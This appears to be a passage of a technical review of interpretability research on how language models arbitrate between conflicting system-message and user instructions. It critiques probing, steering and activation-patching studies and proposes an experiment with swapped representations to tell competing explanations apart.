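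The 80% probably understates what surface features can predict. That classifier adds up a separate effect for each feature, so it can't capture a tendency to follow one constraint over its rival regardless of which message contains each. Suppose a model always answers in English when one message asks for English and the other for Spanish. To predict which message it will follow, a classifier has to combine which constraints conflict with which message contains each one. Some of the 17-point gap may come from such combinations.

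But suppose the whole gap is real. Let $d$ be the logit of the user's word minus the logit of the system message's word. If the user's instruction contributes 3 and the system message contributes −2, then $d = 1$. If the network instead selects the user's instruction early, then $d = 3$. A probe could decode which instruction wins in both cases, but only in the first does anything in the network support the system message's word.

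The probe used by Balp-Straffon and colleagues usually predicts correctly which instruction the model will follow. This does not support their conclusion that arbitration can be "readable even when it loses at the output layer", because the outcome the probe reads is the one that appears in the output. Evidence that a losing instruction remains readable would require a different probe, one that recovers the system message's instruction using only trials where the model follows the user instead.

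In *PRISM*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) trained an interpreter to list all the instructions in a prompt from activations recorded while Qwen3.5-9B wrote its response, without access to the prompt. The interpreter scored 0.754 on a measure that rewards correct items and penalises invented ones, against 0.532 for the best earlier method. They distinguish the instructions a model represents from the subset that steers its behaviour, and describe their method as a first step towards finding that subset. When two instructions conflict, the interpreter could therefore list the one the model didn't follow even if it had no effect on the response.

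In some failures, the losing instruction may drop out well before the model weighs it against the other. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, sorted failures by what three models wrote in their reasoning before they answered. The reasoning either omitted the higher-priority instruction, mentioned both instructions but ranked them wrongly, or ranked them correctly but was followed by an answer that ignored the ranking. When Qwen3.6-35B-A3B broke formatting rules, wrong ranking was the main problem if the conflicting messages were close together. Omission became the main problem as more unrelated conversation separated them.

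Written reasoning is an imperfect record of what a network computes, as Kariyappa and Suh acknowledge, so an instruction missing from the text may still be present in the activations. In another of their experiments, a system message told Gemma-4-31B to answer only in English, and the user later asked for French. Compliance with the system message fell from 61.7% to zero as the number of intervening exchanges rose from one to eight. When a separate prompt asked whether the instructions conflicted, the model still detected the conflict almost perfectly. The model could therefore use the English instruction when asked about it, even when it didn't follow it, but this doesn't show whether the instruction still made a French answer less likely in those failures.

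### Steering the outcome

Balp-Straffon and colleagues also tried to change which instruction the model followed. They chose four conflicts, trained a probe on each at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, and averaged the four probe directions. They then added a multiple of the average to the residual stream while the model wrote. Among coherent responses, the share that followed the system message rose from 13.2% to 53.0%.

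This large effect shows that something along that direction influences the outcome, but not how many variables are involved. In the trial with $d = 1$, for example, steering might change $d$ to −3, so that the system message wins. The added vector could have raised the system message's contribution from 2 to 6, lowered the user's from 3 to −1, or changed a single decision variable from 1 to −3. The output is the same in all three cases, so one effective direction doesn't show that either instruction's effect can be altered separately.

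The direction that best separated the two outcomes worked poorly for steering, raising compliance only to 15.6%. One likely reason is that the method used to build it gives extra weight to directions along which activations vary little. Even a tiny difference along such a direction can separate two groups cleanly, but later layers needn't respond much to it. A direction can therefore predict an outcome without having much effect on it, which is also why parasite features are possible.

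The successful direction also looks less like a general switch between system and user because it worked in only six of the eight arrangements (four conflicts, each tested again with the two requests swapped). When the system message asked for plain text and the user asked for JSON, 85% of coherent responses followed the system message, but steering had almost no effect when the requests were swapped. A vector that partly represents "write plain text" would produce this pattern. The automatic check was also fallible. In one steered response, the model used the future tense instead of the past, and the check counted this as the present tense that the system message had requested.

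Each of the four probe directions, used alone at a somewhat lower strength, produced between 11% and 26% compliance, while their average produced 39.5%. Averaging may cancel what is specific to each conflict and leave a component they share, but the researchers tested the average on the same four conflicts they had used to compute it. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes trained on one category of constraint predicted which instruction would win with 68% accuracy within that category and at chance, 50% on average, in other categories. In gpt-oss-20b, accuracy was 65% within a category and 56% across categories. If these networks have a decision variable, it probably isn't one linear direction that serves every kind of conflict.

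### Opposed contributions to one word

*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) compares conflicts between system and user instructions with conflicts between social authorities. In the social prompts, the user gave both instructions but attributed them to different sources, such as a chief executive and an intern, or a majority and a minority. Zeng trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to predict which instruction would win. The probe direction for system–user conflicts was nearly orthogonal to those for social conflicts, which Zeng interprets as distinct subspaces.

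This comparison is between two kinds of conflict, so it can't show whether the two instructions in one conflict have separate variables. The angle is also weaker evidence than it looks, because many different directions can separate the same two groups in a space with thousands of dimensions. When Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained probes by three standard methods on the same conflicts in the same model, two of the three pairs of directions were also nearly at right angles.

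Zeng's second method measures the effect of the instructions more closely. For each prompt, it adds up what the attention heads contribute directly from each instruction's words to the logit of the answer's first word. The totals for the two instructions are $C_A$ and $C_B$, and they have opposite signs when one instruction raised the logit and the other lowered it. This happened in 25.61% of system–user prompts and 16.42% of prompts that set a majority against a minority.

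Zeng calls these cases "conflict detection". But opposed contributions to a sum may not amount to competition, and here the sum concerns only one word. An instruction that lowered the logit of every word equally would count as opposed, even though it changed no probabilities. The totals also leave out everything that passes through the feed-forward blocks on the way.

Among the opposed cases, Zeng reports that the system message won 10.92% and the majority 71.74%. (The paper describes these as shares of all prompts, but 71.74% of all prompts can't belong to a group that makes up 16.42% of them.) Winning is defined by the shares

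$$S_A = \frac{C_A}{C_A + C_B}, \qquad S_B = \frac{C_B}{C_A + C_B}$$

and $A$ wins if $S_A$ is positive and $S_B$ negative. If $C_A = -3$ and $C_B = 1$, then $S_A = 1.5$ and $S_B = -0.5$, so $A$ wins although it pushed *against* the word the model chose. The measure therefore identifies the larger contribution, not the instruction that the model obeyed.

Zeng also tried to make the model obey system messages by adding a steering vector, the average difference between activations on majority–minority prompts and on system–user prompts. In one example, the system message asked for fewer than 5 words and the user asked for at least 30. Steering shortened the answer, as the system message required, but it also shortened the answer when the system message asked for the longer answer and the user for the shorter one. Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction-following regardless of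 the role that gives the instruction.

The examples also support a weaker interpretation, that the vector causes repetition and so satisfies a request for many uses of a word, whoever makes it. At high strengths, the model stopped writing coherent English. When the system message asked for at least ten uses of "like" and the user asked for fewer than two, the steered answer contained 20. When the two requests were swapped, it contained 339, because the model had started to repeat one phrase. Random vectors of the same length also shortened the answers in one of the two arrangements, so part of the effect may be general disruption.

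### How an instruction reaches the answer

Experiments with a single instruction give a better idea of where its variable might be. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo-2 models on pairs of tasks with the same query, such as naming an animal's usual colour and saying whether it can fly. They copied the activations at the last token of the instruction into a prompt that contained only the query and a filler token. This made the right answer rank higher, so the models had stored usable information about the instruction before processing the query.

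A linear probe on these activations identified the task the instruction described with over 98% accuracy. But the activations' effects did not add up linearly, since copying two layers together helped more than the sum of copying each alone. The rank-based scale can produce this pattern by itself, because a word gains much less on it by climbing from 100th to 10th place than from 10th to 1st. However, the researchers found the same pattern in the logits, so the scale isn't the whole explanation. Swapping activations at a single layer could therefore miss much of an instruction's influence.

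Bigoulaeva and colleagues also traced the paths along which information reached the answer. Different instructions engaged similar attention heads in the early layers and different ones later, so they called the stored instructions "circuit selectors". If an instruction works by selecting a path, a model given two conflicting instructions might select one path early and use only that one, or it might partly activate both. The experiment doesn't show which happens, because each prompt contained only one instruction and the researchers traced the paths without intervening on them.

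Studies looking for where Llama-3.1-8B decides between conflicting instructions have pointed to different layers. Zeng's probes improved quickly up to about layer 10 of 32 and then levelled off. Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered the model successfully at layer 12, but their best probe was at layer 26. In *Diagnose, Localize, Align*, Wan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared attention patterns on prompts with and without a conflict and found the largest changes mainly in layers 18 to 22. They attribute these changes to a "local arbitration mechanism", but the two kinds of prompt also contain different words, which alone would make some heads attend differently. These results are compatible, because an outcome can be readable in one layer and easy to change in another. None shows where support for one instruction interacts with support for the other.

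Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, offer a useful method for such tests. Their prompts gave two facts, such as a fruit and a metal, and asked for one of them. They replaced the activations at the instruction word "fruit" with those from a prompt that asked for the metal. The swap usually changed the answer up to a certain layer, which varied with the model and the task, and almost never did after it. Swaps at the last token of the prompt then began to change the answer, though less often. The instruction's influence had apparently moved from the instruction's words to later positions.

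### An experiment that would separate the explanations

None of these studies replaced the variable for one instruction during a conflict while leaving the other instruction's variable unchanged. An experimenter could do this with the conflict in which the system message asks for "Hello" and the user asks for "Greetings", because the first word of the reply shows which instruction the model followed and its logits are easy to measure. Each instruction would also have a neutral substitute of the same length, such as an instruction to use short paragraphs.

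The experimenter first measures each instruction paired with a neutral one. Suppose the user's instruction gives $d = 3$ and the system message gives $d = -2$. Two neutral instructions give $d = 0$ after correcting for any general preference between the two words.

The experimenter next finds the variables without using any conflicts. A learned rotation divides the activations into a part for the system message, a part for the user's instruction and a remainder. The base prompt might pair a system message containing the "Hello" instruction with a neutral user request, and the source might pair a neutral system message with the user instruction "Greetings". Replacing only the system part should remove the support for "Hello" and add none for "Greetings", so the result should be 0. If the swapped part held the whole outcome, the result would be 3. The experimenter trains the rotation on many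 such pairs, leaving out every swap that would combine the two greeting instructions, and then freezes the rotation.

The experimenter only then turns to conflict trials in which the model follows the user's instruction. The source prompt has neutral instructions in both the system and user parts. One run replaces the system part, and another replaces the user part. The table gives the predicted values of $d$.

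| Conflict trial | Two opposed processes | Early selection | Joint function with one outcome variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| System part replaced | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| User part replaced | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| User's instruction twice as strong, no swap | 4 | 6 | not fixed |

The second row matters most. If the losing instruction was opposing the winner, removing it should increase the winner's lead by 2. Under early selection there is nothing to remove, and under the joint function the swap introduces the neutral outcome. In the third row, opposition predicts that "Hello" will lead by exactly as much as it did without a rival. For the last row, the experimenter could repeat the user's instruction until it alone gives 6, then add the system message.

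Fixing the rotation in advance also makes lookup tables like network C unlikely to pass. Linear swaps succeed in C if the experimenter can use all four inputs to choose the map. But the only unit active during a conflict in C is inactive on every other input, so a map trained without conflicts would succeed only by luck.

The model reads the system message first, so the activations over its words can't depend on what the user writes later. Replacing those activations in an early layer is close to editing the prompt. The same is true of the activations over the user's words, and replacing them that early would give −2 even under early selection, as deleting the cue did in network D. The experimenter should therefore start where Pola and Balasubramanian's method shows the words losing their influence, include every position from the end of the user's instruction to the end of the prompt, and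 swap several neighbouring layers together. As the swap moves to deeper layers, the result of replacing the user part should change from −2 to 0 under early selection when the swap passes the point of selection. Under opposition, it should stay near −2 until the two contributions merge.

*When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills* (2026) reports an experiment on prompts where a retrieved text conflicts with a described skill. Replacing the whole residual stream at the decisive step with its value from a run without the conflict restored the right answer's lead much more than replacing the activations over either text. This result can't distinguish between the three explanations, because they all predict it: the state at that step contains whatever the network has already computed.

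Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, shows why the swaps also need controls. In Qwen2.5-7B, one attention head seemed to carry the operation, addition or subtraction, in problems about clock times. Removing it and four others hurt performance, the operation could be decoded from the heads' activations, and restoring the head's own activation repaired most of the damage from its removal. Quirke then moved the head's activation from an addition problem to a subtraction problem, and the log-probability of the answer that addition would give rose by 1.209. But an activation from another subtraction problem raised it by 1.338, so the head was carrying something broader than "add".

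In the greeting experiment, the matching control uses a source prompt that asks for "Hello" in different words. Replacing the system part with its value from that prompt should leave $d$ at 1. A random change of the same size should have little effect, and so should a map trained to let the system message choose between two unrelated words. Recording the logit of a third greeting, such as "Welcome", would also show whether the losing instruction lowers the logit of "Greetings" or only raises that of "Hello".

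A null result in the second row would be the hardest to interpret. Quirke found a vector that raised success on a comparison task from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. So a map that works when instructions don't conflict may fail when they do, even if the instruction the model doesn't follow is active. The same map should therefore pass a test on conflict trials where the model follows the system message, because replacing the system part has to change the answer there. If the map passes that test but has no effect on trials where the model doesn't follow the system message, early selection becomes the better explanation at that depth, though the instructions could still have competed in an earlier layer.

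Swapping the two greetings between the system and user messages would show whether the variables track the instructions or the words. Changing the order of the messages, in models that allow it, would show whether the variables track role or position. If they track position, the network could still contain two opposed processes, but "first instruction" and "later instruction" would be better labels for them than "system" and "user".

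The answer may also differ between networks with identical behaviour. Quirke trained three small transformers, differing only in their random seed, to add or subtract according to a cue, and all three learned the task perfectly. Only one stored the cue in a compact form that could be swapped into another problem. In that network, adding a vector for the opposite operation raised the share of answers that matched that operation from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the strongest random vector.
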